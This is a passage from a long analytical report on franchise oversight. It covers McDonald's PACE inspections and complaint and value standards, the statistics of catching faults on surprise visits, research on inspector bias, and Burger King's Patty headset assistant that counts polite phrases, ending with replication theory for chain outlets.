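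Congress may settle the matter for both laws. On 2 December the House of Representatives passed the American Franchise Act by 231 votes to 187. Under the bill, a franchisor would be a joint employer only if it had substantial, direct and immediate control over essential terms such as wages, hiring, discipline and supervision (Henderson, 2026, *American Franchise Act Passes House*). Setting an outlet's opening hours would not be enough by itself. The bill is now with a Senate committee, and its supporters hope to attach it to a year-end spending bill (Sorter, 2026, *NRA eyes year-end funding bill as path for franchise joint-employer law*). If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends on 3 January, supporters will have to start again with both chambers controlled by Democrats, most of whom voted against the bill in the House.

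The bill would not necessarily settle claims under state law, which has its own tests. In *Salazar v. McDonald's*, a case under state law, a federal appeals court held that McDonald's was not an employer of a Californian franchisee's workers. One judge dissented and, according to the law firm Manatt, would have considered what McDonald's allegedly knew about the franchisee's wage violations.

The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, argues that the bill overlooks indirect control. Henderson reports that it told senators that brands shape staffing and schedules through their policies, software and standards, and that the bill would leave only the local owner to pay for violations these cause. There is some evidence of a problem. Ji and Weil (2015), whose research the FTC's staff cite, found that franchised fast-food restaurants broke minimum-wage and overtime laws more than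 comparable company-owned ones. A franchisee keeps most of what he saves on wages, and if the franchisor fixes his opening hours, suppliers and equipment, wages may be the easiest cost left to cut.

Tests based on direct control also affect what a franchisor chooses to inspect. A field consultant can safely order a franchisee to repair a warm refrigerator, because that is quality control. But if the consultant notices that the cook has worked 14 hours without overtime pay, the franchisor's lawyers may prefer that he not intervene, since that could look like control over the staff. As a result, the franchisor may know very little about how the franchisee treats its workers, even if it monitors the equipment closely.

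## Scored audits at McDonald's since 2023

In the 1970s, the McDonald's field consultants who coached franchisees also gave their restaurants letter grades. In January 2023, the company handed much of the grading in the United States to outside inspectors under its Performance and Customer Excellence (PACE) programme. McDonald's uses the results to help decide whether a franchisee may open more restaurants.

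### How PACE works

McDonald's already used PACE in several other countries. It says it first presented the inspections to American franchisees in 2019, and it delayed them twice before they began. According to QSRweb's *New grading system concerns McDonald's franchisees* (2022), company staff and outside assessors were to visit each restaurant six to ten times, on top of local health inspections. An assessment cycle lasts 12 months.

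The visits cover food safety, cleanliness, service and quality. Franchisees in Restaurant Business' *Franchisee fear, anger mount as McDonald's intensifies inspections* described inspectors putting on gloves, opening up machines and looking for dirt on the wheels of carts. Inspectors also watch people work and record a violation if, for example, someone salts fries with fewer than the standard three passes of the shaker.

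Some visits are scheduled and others are unannounced. In 2023 a small franchisee had to pass 75 per cent of the unannounced visits to be allowed to expand, and a large one had to pass 90 per cent. These thresholds applied to the franchisee's whole business, so one bad restaurant could stop the owner of several good ones from expanding.

Failing did not mean losing the restaurant, but franchisees who are not in good standing generally can't open more restaurants or sign a new contract when the old one expires, according to Bloomberg's *McDonald's franchisees that fail inspections have a quicker path to recovery* (2023). McDonald's can refuse permission to expand without going to court, whereas removing Raymond Dayan from Paris took six years of litigation. The penalty matters much more to a franchisee who wants a fourth restaurant or whose contract ends next year than to one who is content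 with three and has 15 years left on the contract.

### The complaint measure

McDonald's also planned to judge franchisees by customer complaints. Customers could take a survey by calling a freephone number after a visit, and the company counted those who chose either of the bottom two boxes on its scale, dissatisfied or highly dissatisfied. It called the result EPB2B, for "employee problem bottom 2 box".

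A franchisee could meet this standard in either of two ways. One was to improve the score at more than half of his restaurants. The other was to have fewer than ten such complaints per 100,000 visits at more than half of them, together with at least 65 per cent positive overall satisfaction among callers.

The average American McDonald's sold about $3.5 million of food and drink in 2022. If customers spent $10 a visit, that was 350,000 visits, and the limit of ten complaints per 100,000 visits allowed 35 a year, or about three a month. A single rude employee, or one customer who kept complaining, could visibly raise a restaurant's complaint rate.

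Luck affects the test of improvement even more. The number of complaints about a restaurant varies from year to year, so a franchisee with one restaurant and no change in service would still see complaints fall, and pass the test, a little less than half the time.

Franchisees also objected that McDonald's had assured them, when it set up the number years earlier, that it would use the answers to help them and not to punish them. The change could also make the information less useful. An owner who uses complaints to find out what is wrong has a reason to encourage unhappy customers to call, but once those complaints can stop him from expanding, he would rather they didn't call.

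### What eight visits can detect

Suppose a restaurant has a fault on 10 per cent of its shifts, such as a refrigerator that gets too warm when the kitchen is busy. An inspector who arrives on a random shift has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Over eight such visits, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent.

| Share of shifts with the fault | Seen at least once in 2 visits | In 8 visits | In 24 visits |
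|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 21% |
| 10% | 19% | 57% | 92% |
| 30% | 51% | 94% | over 99% |

Eight visits a year will therefore nearly always expose a restaurant that is bad much of the time, but they are a poor way to find a rare fault. If a grill undercooks meat on one shift in a hundred, an inspector will see it happen about once in 12 years. McDonald's has to rely on the equipment, the staff's own temperature checks or continuous monitoring to guard against faults like that.

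McDonald's can learn far more from the same visits about the chain as a whole than about any one outlet. Eight visits a year to each of its 13,500 American restaurants add up to 108,000. A refrigerator fault that affects a tenth of all shifts would appear on about 10,800 inspection forms. Head office could then be quite sure that the problem was general, even though inspectors had missed it at many of the affected restaurants.

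The calculation assumes that visits fall evenly over all shifts and that an inspector always spots a fault. Neither is quite true, so the real chances of catching one are probably lower.

Luck also affects who reaches the 75 per cent threshold, which takes six passes in a year of eight surprise visits. A franchisee whose only restaurant passes 80 per cent of visits in the long run will miss it about one year in five. A worse restaurant, with a long-run pass rate of only 60 per cent, will reach it nearly one year in three.

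The owner of a single restaurant has to run it well enough to pass nine visits in ten on average to be reasonably safe, which lowers the risk of missing the threshold to 4 per cent. This may be one reason franchisees put so much work into preparing for the visits.

Luck affects larger franchisees' yearly pass rates less because they get more visits. With 100 surprise visits a year and a long-run pass rate of 80 per cent, a franchisee would fall below 75 per cent in only about 9 per cent of years. But the largest franchisees had to reach 90 per cent, and one with 200 visits a year and a long-run rate of 92 per cent would still miss that target about one year in eight.

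### The company's evidence

McDonald's argues that cleaner and faster restaurants sell more. Its chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, told investors in early 2023 that PACE "clearly drives operational improvements". The company said the inspections had improved customer satisfaction and speed in the United Kingdom, drive-through service in Spain and customer satisfaction in France.

That summer, Restaurant Business reported that, according to the company, food safety performance at its American restaurants was at a record high and their scores on its operations assessment had risen 5.1 per cent in a year. Joe Erlinger, the head of McDonald's in the United States, said that customers were more satisfied, drive-through times were shorter and fewer workers were quitting. Sales at existing American restaurants had grown by 10.3 per cent in the second quarter, and executives gave PACE some of the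 credit.

The sales figure is weak evidence, because sales had also grown by 10.3 per cent in the last quarter of 2022, before PACE began. Much of that earlier growth came from menu price increases of about 10 per cent. Some of the 5.1 per cent rise in inspection scores may reflect better preparation rather than better restaurants, because franchisees had been through test inspections in 2022 and knew what was on the form.

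Customer satisfaction and drive-through times are more convincing, since they don't depend on what an inspector writes down. But Erlinger also said that restaurants had more employees than before, and extra staff would shorten the queue with or without inspections. McDonald's started PACE everywhere on the same day. If it had started in half of its American regions and waited a year in the others, it could have compared the two groups.

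### The franchisees' objections

The National Owners Association, an independent group of McDonald's franchisees, surveyed owners in 2022. Only 3 per cent thought the PACE standards accurately reflected how restaurants operated, and more than 80 per cent said the programme would not help the company's "people-first" goals, according to Restaurant Dive. The association opposed the programme, and it ran the survey before the official start, so owners were judging the plan and perhaps a few trial visits. Even so, if the standards had been popular, only a very unrepresentative group of owners would have produced a figure as low as 3 per cent.

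Many of the complaints were about time. Franchisees told Restaurant Business that a business with five to 15 restaurants could get 100 visits a year, and one said his management teams spent a third of the year preparing for them. At 100 visits, that is a little more than a day each. This would be a heavy burden for a supervisor who looks after all the restaurants, though each restaurant manager would face perhaps ten visits. Several franchisees said managers had left because of the inspections, often for a competitor nearby.

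A restaurant can prepare for a surprise visit only by being ready all the time, which is what McDonald's wants. The effort is wasted only if it goes into things that matter to no one but the inspector. For example, customers may care very little whether cart wheels are clean, and would rather not wait longer while an employee cleans them.

Franchisees also objected that they got no credit for mistakes they fixed on the spot. If an employee salts the fries too few times and the manager corrects him at once, the inspector still marks a violation. This rule has some merit, since the manager may be watching closely only because an inspector is there, and the mistake shows what the employee does when left alone. But a restaurant where managers notice and correct mistakes is better run than one where they don't, and the form doesn't record this important difference.

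Some franchisees said the inspectors were young and inexperienced or came from other industries. McDonald's replied that all were either its own staff or certified food safety auditors. Some owners expected to spend up to $15,000 a restaurant to be sure of passing, while the company said PACE required no investment. One franchisee guessed that about half of owners would now qualify to expand, compared with 95 per cent the year before. McDonald's said the "vast majority" still qualified. The franchisees spoke anonymously, and nobody outside the company could check either figure.

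### The changes of 2023 and what came after

In the summer of 2023 McDonald's relaxed some of the rules. It stopped inspecting on Sundays, at least for a time, and stopped penalizing franchisees for equipment they could not repair because parts were delayed. It postponed the complaint standard. It promised 48 hours' notice by email before a follow-up visit, and it let franchisees regain good standing by passing two follow-ups in a row. Before the change, they also had to wait for regular inspections, and the wait could last six months or more.

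Each of these changes made the programme fairer or less disruptive, but some also made it less informative. If the Sunday crew is the weakest of the week, no inspector will find out. A follow-up with two days' notice can show that the franchisee knows how to fix a problem, but not that the problem stays fixed. A restaurant that passes half its surprise visits would pass two in a row one time in four, and its chances are presumably much better when the owner knows the date.

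David Bear, who chaired the National Owners Association, called the changes an improvement but said they did not go far enough. "We're never opposed to grading," he said, but he wanted each assessment cycle to last 18 to 24 months instead of 12. He also wanted McDonald's to drop the complaint measure and agree on a new one with franchisees.

PACE continued abroad, and McDonald's Japan's *Sustainability Report 2024* lists it among the company's audit schemes. It is less clear how much of the 2023 version survives in the United States. McDonald's web page *Food Quality, Safety & Taste* describes third-party audits, with follow-up visits by third-party and internal staff, but gives no pass marks. A company *Overall Food Safety Fact Sheet* lists two on-site third-party food safety audits a year. Two visits alone would have a 19 per cent chance of catching a fault that appears on one shift in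 ten.

Service in American restaurants still got worse in 2026. On the company's second-quarter earnings call, Kempczinski blamed a fall in customer traffic on poor execution, according to Customer Experience Dive. McDonald's had introduced so many new menu items that orders took longer and customers were less satisfied. An inspector could have recorded the slow service, but a franchisee could not have fixed it by training staff harder, because head office had created the extra work.

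### Mystery shoppers and surprise visits

A mystery shopper is someone a company pays to visit an outlet posing as an ordinary customer and report on it. Typically the shopper orders a particular meal, notes how long it takes, checks that the order is right, looks at the tables and toilets, and fills in a questionnaire soon after leaving. The receipt proves the visit took place. The anonymous callers Domino's used to check on Daniel Poff's pizza shop did the same job by telephone.

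Surprise audits, such as PACE visits, are better evidence about the state of the equipment than about how people behave. Staff cannot clean the kitchen the night before, as they can for an announced audit, but they know what is happening as soon as a stranger puts on gloves and opens the ice machine. By then it is too late to remove a month of grease, but employees can still start washing their hands properly.

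Mystery shoppers see how staff treat customers when nobody seems to be checking, but they can't take the refrigerator's temperature or read the cleaning records. Each shopper also sees only one order and may misremember it. A chain that wants to check both its kitchens and its customer service therefore needs audits as well as mystery shoppers.

It is unclear how much difference the warning makes. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied audits of factories that supplied large brands, where announced audits came with several weeks' notice. Audits found 6.5 violations on average, and unannounced ones found only 0.2 more than announced ones at the same factory, a difference that could have been due to chance. But the factory violations included problems such as too few emergency exits, which managers can't fix in a few weeks. Cleaning a dirty restaurant kitchen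 before an audit is much easier.

Unannounced visits may also be predictable. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, studied American nursing homes, where inspectors come unannounced but on a fairly regular schedule. The homes made less effort just after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and patients' survival followed the same pattern. The paper's revised version estimates that making the timing truly unpredictable would increase effort by as much as carrying out 10 per cent more inspections would.

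A restaurant that knew it would get eight visits in a 12-month cycle could behave in the same way. If the eighth visit came in October, the owner could relax until the new year. McDonald's could prevent this by giving every restaurant a small chance of a visit each week, however many it had already had. But some restaurants would then get four visits and others 12, which franchisees might reasonably think unfair.

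### Inspectors' errors

A score depends on the inspector as well as on the restaurant. Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing firm carried out between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results. The firm chose its teams mainly by language and availability, and made sure that each included a qualified lead auditor, so it probably didn't send the strictest people to the worst factories.

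Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations (about 5.9 instead of 6.5) when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. They reported 4 per cent fewer when a team member had audited the factory before. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses would find about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. A graduate degree made no clear difference. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams.

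These effects are modest on average, but an audit can fail completely. In 2012 auditors certified the working conditions at a factory in Pakistan. A few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits.

In PACE the franchisor appoints the inspectors, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Franchisees complained that the inspectors were inexperienced and feared they would record unfair violations. The research on factory audits gives another reason to worry about inexperience, because it suggests that poorly trained inspectors mostly miss real violations.

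The research also bears on whether a field consultant who knows a restaurant should grade it. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) used Florida restaurant inspection records from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 per cent more violations than those who had been there before. They found no sign that owners had won over the regular inspectors. The explanations they favour are that inspectors pay closer attention on a first visit and that restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and concentrate on that.

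The second explanation describes a common way of gaming a score. If an inspector always checks the ice machine and never looks behind the fryer, the restaurant will clean the ice machine and can neglect the space behind the fryer. Changing inspectors helps because the owner can't know the next one's habits, but it doesn't help if every inspector uses a form that leaves out that space.

An inspector's schedule also affects how many violations they cite. Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed thousands of food safety inspections by local health departments in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*. Inspectors cited 3.15 per cent fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, or about 9 per cent fewer by the fourth. They cited 5.07 per cent fewer when a visit risked making them finish work late. They also carried their impressions between unrelated establishments, so that each violation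 at one raised the number cited at the next by 1.51 per cent.

The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, measures the hours an inspector has already spent inspecting that day instead of counting visits. It estimates that inspectors would find 11 per cent more violations if tiredness and late finishes had no effect and the extra alertness after a bad inspection doubled. The study's 12,017 inspections averaged 2.42 violations, according to Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, so 11 per cent is about one more violation in every four inspections.

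Ibanez and Toffel calculate that this would reduce US hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 44 per cent, which is hard to believe. They apply a ratio from Jin and Leslie's work on the Los Angeles grade cards to all such admissions nationwide, including those caused by food eaten at home. They also assume that the violations tired inspectors overlook are as dangerous as the ones they report. They acknowledge that the figure would halve if the overlooked violations were half as dangerous.

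For a franchisee near the threshold, the inspector's timetable probably matters less than which shift the inspector sees. But a chain can correct for the timetable cheaply by limiting how many visits an inspector makes in a day and varying their order. Otherwise, a restaurant that inspectors always visit last will keep getting slightly better scores than it deserves.

### Judging franchisees on value

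Since January 2026 McDonald's has also assessed whether its franchisees offer customers good value. Menu prices had risen about 40 per cent since 2019 as food and wage costs rose. McDonald's had struggled to keep low-income customers, and its executives suggested that everyday prices were to blame.

According to McDonald's *Supplemental Information on Global Franchising Standards Update*, franchisees still set their own prices under the new standard, with the help of outside advisers, and the company will "holistically assess the outcomes of those decisions". McDonald's uses franchisees' scores on the franchising standards as a whole to help decide whether they may expand or renew.

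An inspector can count a worker's passes with a salt shaker to check that the procedure was followed, but no single price for a Big Mac is correct in both Iowa and California. McDonald's has to look at the results of the franchisee's decisions and allow for local conditions. In practice the standard covers both results and procedure. Restaurant Business' *McDonald's is making value part of its franchise standards* reported that the company would consider business performance. It would also consider whether franchisees used its pricing tools, worked with the consultants and supported national promotions, though a franchisee can do all three and still charge too much.

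The standard also revives the old conflict over discounts, because McDonald's collects rent and royalties as a percentage of sales. Suppose they total 20 per cent, and a $10 meal costs the franchisee $5 in food and other expenses that rise with each sale. If the franchisee cuts the price to $9, he needs 36 per cent more customers to earn as much as before, while McDonald's needs only 11 per cent more.

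Restaurant Business' *With its new value standard, McDonald's makes another big change* reported that the National Owners Association warned franchisees might get bad evaluations based on "evolving or subjective criteria". The association also feared that owners in expensive places would have to charge less than they could afford. McDonald's said it would take local circumstances into account, but that requires judgement, and a franchisee can dispute a judgement more easily than a thermometer reading. McDonald's first messages gave few details of how it would enforce the value standard.

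By the middle of the year, the standard had not got all restaurants to follow McDonald's pricing. In April the company added a cheaper tier to its American value menu, priced under $3, but only 60 to 65 per cent of restaurants followed that pricing, according to Zacks, an investment research firm. Franchisees evidently still felt free to refuse, at least while the penalty was a lower score at a future review.

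The pricing tools have also become controversial. In October, Littman reported in *McDonald's navigates pushback over Next initiatives* (2026) on a lawsuit that accused McDonald's of using a price recommendation tool to work out what customers would be willing to pay. If the tool does this, a franchisee who follows its advice could score well for using it while charging his customers more.

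## Software that recites the manual and monitors staff at Burger King

In February 2026 Burger King announced that it was testing a voice assistant called Patty in about 500 American restaurants. Patty runs on a model from OpenAI and works through the headsets staff already wear. It serves partly as a manual, since workers can ask it how to make a menu item. It also does some of an inspector's work, and can analyse every conversation at the drive-through, whereas a McDonald's inspector may watch a worker salt fries a few times a year. Patty counts how often staff say "welcome", "please" and "thank you".

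### What Patty does and where it is

A worker who forgets what goes into a limited-time burger can ask Patty aloud and keep both hands on the food. Patty can also talk someone through cleaning a milkshake machine. According to The Jerusalem Post, it draws on data from kitchen equipment, stock records, staff schedules and digital orders. If the Diet Coke runs low or a customer reports a dirty toilet by scanning a code, Patty alerts the manager. When an ingredient runs out, the system can take the affected items off the menu boards immediately and off the other ordering channels within about 15 minutes.

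Patrick Doyle, executive chairman of Burger King's owner, Restaurant Brands International, told investors that workers used to take more than a day to replace an empty flavour cartridge in a drinks machine. With Patty they took an hour, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Burger King to bring AI-based voice coach to Canada later this year* (2026). This is believable, but a warning light on the machine might have worked about as well.

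Accounts of the rollout differ, partly because Patty, the headset voice, belongs to a larger system of web and phone apps called BK Assistant. A spokesperson told Entrepreneur that BK Assistant would be available to all of the roughly 6,600 American restaurants by the end of 2026, while Patty was still being piloted in 500 (*Fast Food Giant Is Using AI to Make Sure Human Employees Say*). But BNN Bloomberg reported a plan to bring Patty itself to every American restaurant by then, and to many of the 380 in Canada.

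As of early December, Burger King did not appear to have published results from the pilot or announced that either plan was complete. In late November, *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) described Patty as in use but did not give the number of restaurants.

The chain's total sales are little evidence of Patty's effect. Burger King overtook Wendy's in 2026 to become the second-largest American burger chain, and Fortune (2026) linked this to years of renovation and marketing. Even if Patty had raised sales by 5 per cent in all 500 pilot restaurants, sales across the American chain would have risen by only about 0.4 per cent.

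Burger King has meanwhile assigned more people to hospitality. In July it created the Your Way Champion, an employee who welcomes customers, checks that orders are right and fixes mistakes, according to MediaPost's *Burger King Launches Whopper Guarantee, Guest-Focused 'Champion' Role* (2026). QSR Web's *Burger King introduces new manager role, Whopper guarantee policy* (2026) attributes the role to customer feedback. The company evidently doesn't expect the headset software to make restaurants friendly by itself.

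### The manual at the moment of need

A printed manual is hard to use when the restaurant is busy, because nobody can leave the grill to look something up. McDonald's put signs above its workstations for this reason. A voice assistant can hold far more information than a sign, and head office can update its answers in every restaurant at once. If a chain raises a cooking temperature, it doesn't have to rely on thousands of managers to replace a page and tell their staff.

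This could save a field consultant a good deal of coaching and make a bad inspection easier to interpret. When workers assemble a burger wrongly, the consultant has to find out whether they don't know the procedure or don't bother to follow it. If they could have asked the software at any time, ignorance is a weaker excuse, and the franchisee may need a warning more than training.

However, workers ask only when they know they are unsure. Someone who has misremembered the recipe will keep making the burger wrong, even though he could ask Patty. Patty also cannot give workers the weeks of practice that new McDonald's workers needed to keep up at a station. If head office enters a wrong figure, every restaurant gets the same mistake.

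The voice may also distract staff. David Pullara, who teaches marketing at York University in Canada, told BNN Bloomberg that it is nearly impossible to give a conversation your full attention with a second voice in your ear. He thought Patty would work better for training, when no customers are waiting.

### Mrs. Fields' cookie software

In the 1980s, the American cookie chain Mrs. Fields had software that told store managers what to do. Tom Richman described it in *Mrs. Fields' Secret Ingredient*, a 1987 article in the business magazine Inc. Each morning the manager typed in what sort of day it was, and the program used sales on similar days to forecast how many customers would come each hour and to tell the manager how much dough to mix. As the manager entered the day's sales, the program revised its forecast. If sales were falling behind, it might suggest offering samples to passers-by.

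The program did much of the forecasting that McDonald's left to its bin workers. It also sent each shop's figures to head office, so the founders, Debbi and Randy Fields, could follow several hundred shops with a small staff.

They owned nearly all of those shops. This fits Lafontaine and Slade's theory that a chain needs franchisees less when it can observe managers cheaply. But in 1988 the company lost money and closed many shops, and it later turned to franchising. Software that could adjust baking quantities for the weather and the day of the week could not make a badly chosen site profitable.

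Restaurant Brands plans to increase the franchised share of its restaurants from just over 95 per cent to 99 per cent by 2028, while installing software that makes them easier to observe. The theory suggests that a chain should franchise less as its restaurants become easier to observe. It may still be right, because franchisees also bring capital, and the software doesn't record much of their useful effort, such as hiring well or calming an angry employee.

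### Observing every order

Every visit by an inspector costs money, but once a restaurant has the headsets, analysing one more order costs almost nothing. This difference matters most for rare faults. If a fault affects one shift in a hundred, an inspector who visits eight times a year would catch it about once in 12 years. In a restaurant with two shifts a day, a sensor that detected the fault only half the time would catch it after about 100 days on average.

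It could also make the threat of termination cheaper to maintain. In the earlier example of an outlet with few repeat customers, software that exposed slacking every year, instead of one year in four, would cut the premium that keeps the franchisee working hard from about $77,000 to about $19,200. This applies only to slacking the software can detect, and a franchisee who knows what it measures can save money on things it doesn't.

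Constant observation also produces many more false alarms. If each restaurant serves 500 orders a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, each restaurant gets one false alarm every two days, which a manager can easily handle, but the American chain gets 3,300 a day. Someone has to decide which alarms are real, so some of the work of monitoring shifts from travelling to restaurants to interpreting data. In the Scientific American article *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, Cornelius König, a psychologist who reviewed research on employee monitoring, says that many companies end up with terabytes of data and no idea what to do with it.

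Patty also covers only part of the restaurant. It analyses speech from when a car arrives at the drive-through until it leaves, according to The Jerusalem Post, and a headset can't detect grease behind the fryer. A field consultant still has to visit, but can use the records to prepare better. If they show that the drinks machine has run dry on four Saturdays in a row, the consultant can go on a Saturday and find out why.

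### What monitoring has done elsewhere

The best evidence from restaurants concerns theft. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 restaurants from five American companies that installed theft-monitoring software. The software searched till records for signs of stealing by waiters and reported them to managers. A waiter might, for example, take cash for a drink and then move the drink onto another table's bill. The restaurants installed the software at different times, so the researchers could compare those that already had it with those that did not yet.

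The theft the software could identify fell by about a fifth, which saved each restaurant little money. But revenue rose by about 7 per cent, or nearly $3,000 a week, with strong growth in drinks. Most of the change came from waiters who stayed rather than from replacing dishonest ones. Waiters who could no longer steal may have sold more to earn more in tips. Part of the increase may also be money that waiters used to pocket in ways the software didn't recognize. The companies chose when to install the software, so other improvements made at the same time could have contributed.

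Burger King shouldn't expect the same result from counting polite phrases. Moving a drink from one bill to another after the customer has paid is a fairly clear sign of theft, but a missing "please" may mean nothing. Waiters can also earn more tips by giving better service, while drive-through workers usually can't.

Research on other workplaces is less encouraging. Daniel Ravid's 2022 meta-analysis combined studies of more than 23,000 people, including call-centre workers and police officers, and found no correlation between monitoring and performance. According to Scientific American, it also found that monitoring tended to increase stress. People who understood how their employer monitored them and how it would use the data thought the treatment fairer than people who got little explanation. An average over such different jobs can hide cases where monitoring works, and the theft software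 may be one of them.

Monitoring one thing can make another worse. A 2020 study found that electronically monitored lorry drivers were less likely to exceed the legal limit on driving hours but more likely to crash, possibly because drivers who can't work longer drive faster. In a restaurant, a worker whose manager watches the friendliness score might say every friendly phrase but check the order less carefully.

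### What a count of polite phrases measures

Burger King's chief digital officer, Thibault Roux, told The Verge that the company worked with franchisees and customers to define friendliness in measurable terms. It then trained the software to recognize the phrases people associated with good service. This is a reasonable starting point, because workers who greet and thank customers are probably friendlier on average, and a restaurant where nobody says "thank you" all weekend probably has a problem.

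The count is also precise. If workers thank 80 per cent of customers, an inspector who listens to 20 orders would typically be out by about 9 percentage points because of chance. Software that analysed 15,000 orders in a month would be out by about a third of a point.

But precision doesn't help if the software counts the wrong thing. A worker who mumbles the right phrases and hands over the wrong bag scores well, while one who greets a regular with "Morning, Sam, the usual?" may score nothing. The count also depends on whether the software understands the speaker, and eWeek's *Burger King’s New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* (2026) noted doubts about whether speech recognition handles regional speech fairly. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of the thank-yous in one town and 80 per cent in another where people speak differently. If staff in both towns thanked every customer,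 their restaurants would still appear about 15 points apart, and more data would not close the gap.

The Jerusalem Post reported that Burger King is also training the system to analyse tone. Tone analysis could distinguish a warm greeting from a bored one, but tone is harder to judge than words. A worker calming a furious customer, for example, may need to sound serious rather than cheerful.

Even a good measure may get worse once managers act on it. The phrases may indicate friendliness now because nobody says them to raise a score. Once staff know the software counts the phrases, they can say them more often without being any friendlier, much as restaurants learn what a regular inspector looks at. The company could check for this by comparing the scores with customer complaints before and after workers learn how the software calculates the scores.

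From 2027, McDonald's plans to introduce a system called ArchIQ in its American restaurants to take drive-through orders, track stock and weigh each bag before it leaves the window, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). Checking bags is easier than monitoring staff, as Burger King's software does, because a low weight can reveal missing fries without relying on the worker's word. Weighing the bag doesn't show whether the fries are cold.

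### Whether it scores individuals

Burger King denies that Patty is for surveillance. "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts," it said in a statement quoted in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets that will track the friendliness of drive-through* (Durbin, 2026). The company called the key words one of many signals that help managers understand service, and said managers could use them to recognize good work. After criticism online, a spokesperson went further and said the system was "not designed to track or evaluate employees saying specific words or phrases", according to CDO Magazine (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the company's own account of the phrases the system detects, unless the spokesperson meant only that it doesn't track individual employees.

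Journalists also disagree about what managers see. Entrepreneur reported a politeness score for every interaction, while eWeek and The Jerusalem Post described combined figures for the whole restaurant. The difference may matter less than it seems, because if one person takes all the drive-through orders on Tuesday evenings, a manager can use the rota to tell whose score it is. Even if the company doesn't enforce a script, a manager who wants a higher score has a reason to enforce one.

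Other chains score individual employees openly. Chang (2024) described Riley, a system used at KFC, Taco Bell and Dairy Queen that collected audio and video and recorded how often employees offered customers a larger size. Its maker advertised individual performance scores.

At a Domino's in North Texas, drivers have to keep an app from Drivosity open during their shifts. It scores each trip from 0 to 100 on speed, braking, acceleration and cornering, and the shop displays the results on a leaderboard. Corrin Kearney, a driver there, told Waite (*AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move*, 2026) that managers write up drivers who score below 85 and that the system eventually locks them out. "Drivosity can effectively fire people," Kearney said. Drivers can lose points for braking suddenly to avoid a collision, and Kearney has to write up colleagues despite knowing this. Neither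 Domino's nor Drivosity responded to Waite's requests for comment.

This is one worker's account of one shop, but it illustrates a general complaint. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) reports that workers say such systems overlook circumstances, set unrealistic expectations and may be biased. Alexandra Mateescu, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, said fast-food companies use their workers "as guinea pigs". Supporters of Patty reply that many fast-food workers get little training and leave quickly, so immediate answers could make the job easier.

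Both sides can be right, because a worker may welcome help with a recipe and resent having every greeting counted. Burger King could offer recipe help without counting greetings. It would lose some information about service, but workers might ask more questions if they did not suspect that the headset was grading them. The company would also have fewer records of how a franchisee's staff behave, which might help it if a court had to decide how closely it controlled them.

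Franchisees have their own reason to be wary. Business News Orange County (2026) carried a report that Patty can compare restaurants' friendliness scores and suggest which measures managers should focus on each day. Burger King calls the scores a coaching aid, but McDonald's once gave its franchisees a similar assurance about customer complaints.

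## Exact copying and outlet failure in a chain of nearly 2,500 shops

An inspection can show that an outlet has departed from the manual, but not whether the departure did any harm. A franchisee may know his town better than head office, and some of the rules he breaks may be wrong for his shop. One group of management scholars argues that he should still copy the original closely, at least at first, and tested the idea on a large American chain of business-services shops.

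### Copying what nobody can fully explain

*Replication as Strategy* (Winter and Szulanski, 2001) presents a theory of how companies grow by copying themselves in two phases. A company first experiments until it has a business that works, then keeps the business stable and reproduces it on a large scale. Ideally it would begin the second phase knowing exactly what to copy, knowledge the paper calls the "Arrow core" after the economist Kenneth Arrow. According to *Replication of Routines and Capabilities* (Friesl and Larty, 2010), the Arrow core would cover everything that makes the business valuable, how to put it into practice and the conditions in which it works.

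No company has such knowledge. Suppose many customers come into a print shop because the copiers stand by the window and passers-by can see that one is free, but the owner credits his low prices. If he writes a manual, he will include the prices and probably leave out the position of the copiers. Someone who copies the whole shop gets both. He may also copy a useless doormat, but that costs him little.

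Winter and Szulanski call the working shop a template. A manual contains only what its author noticed and could put into words, while a template also contains things that nobody has noticed. If a new shop performs poorly, its owner can go back to the template and look for differences.

Friesl and Larty cite a mathematical analysis by Rivkin, who found that even a slight deviation can spoil the whole copy of a complex business. For example, a shop that opens at nine instead of eight may miss the courier's morning collection, and then lose the customers who came to post parcels and stayed to make photocopies.

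The chip maker Intel copied one of its factories so exactly that the new building had a door leading nowhere, because the original door had led to another building. Szulanski tells this story in INSEAD Knowledge's *Knowledge transfer* and admits that it may seem a bit extreme.

*Template use and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer* (Jensen and Szulanski, 2007) provides evidence that templates help. It follows Rank Xerox, now Xerox Europe, through three attempts over eight years to spread practices across 15 countries. The first and third attempts succeeded. Szulanski told INSEAD Knowledge that the second failed mainly because it lacked a working example. All three had equal support from top management. However, three attempts are not many, and other things may have changed between them. Szulanski himself says that employees sometimes feign enthusiasm for a management project until attention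 moves elsewhere.

Manuals can also help with copying. Friesl, Larty and Jacobs, in *Putting strategy into action*, studied a chain of 56 outlets that gave its franchisees 15 documents and other tools for sales and marketing, including "Ten Commandments" for selling. They found that the way franchisees used this material sometimes helped them follow the chain's routines and sometimes left the paperwork disconnected from the work itself.

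### The chain and its recommended mix

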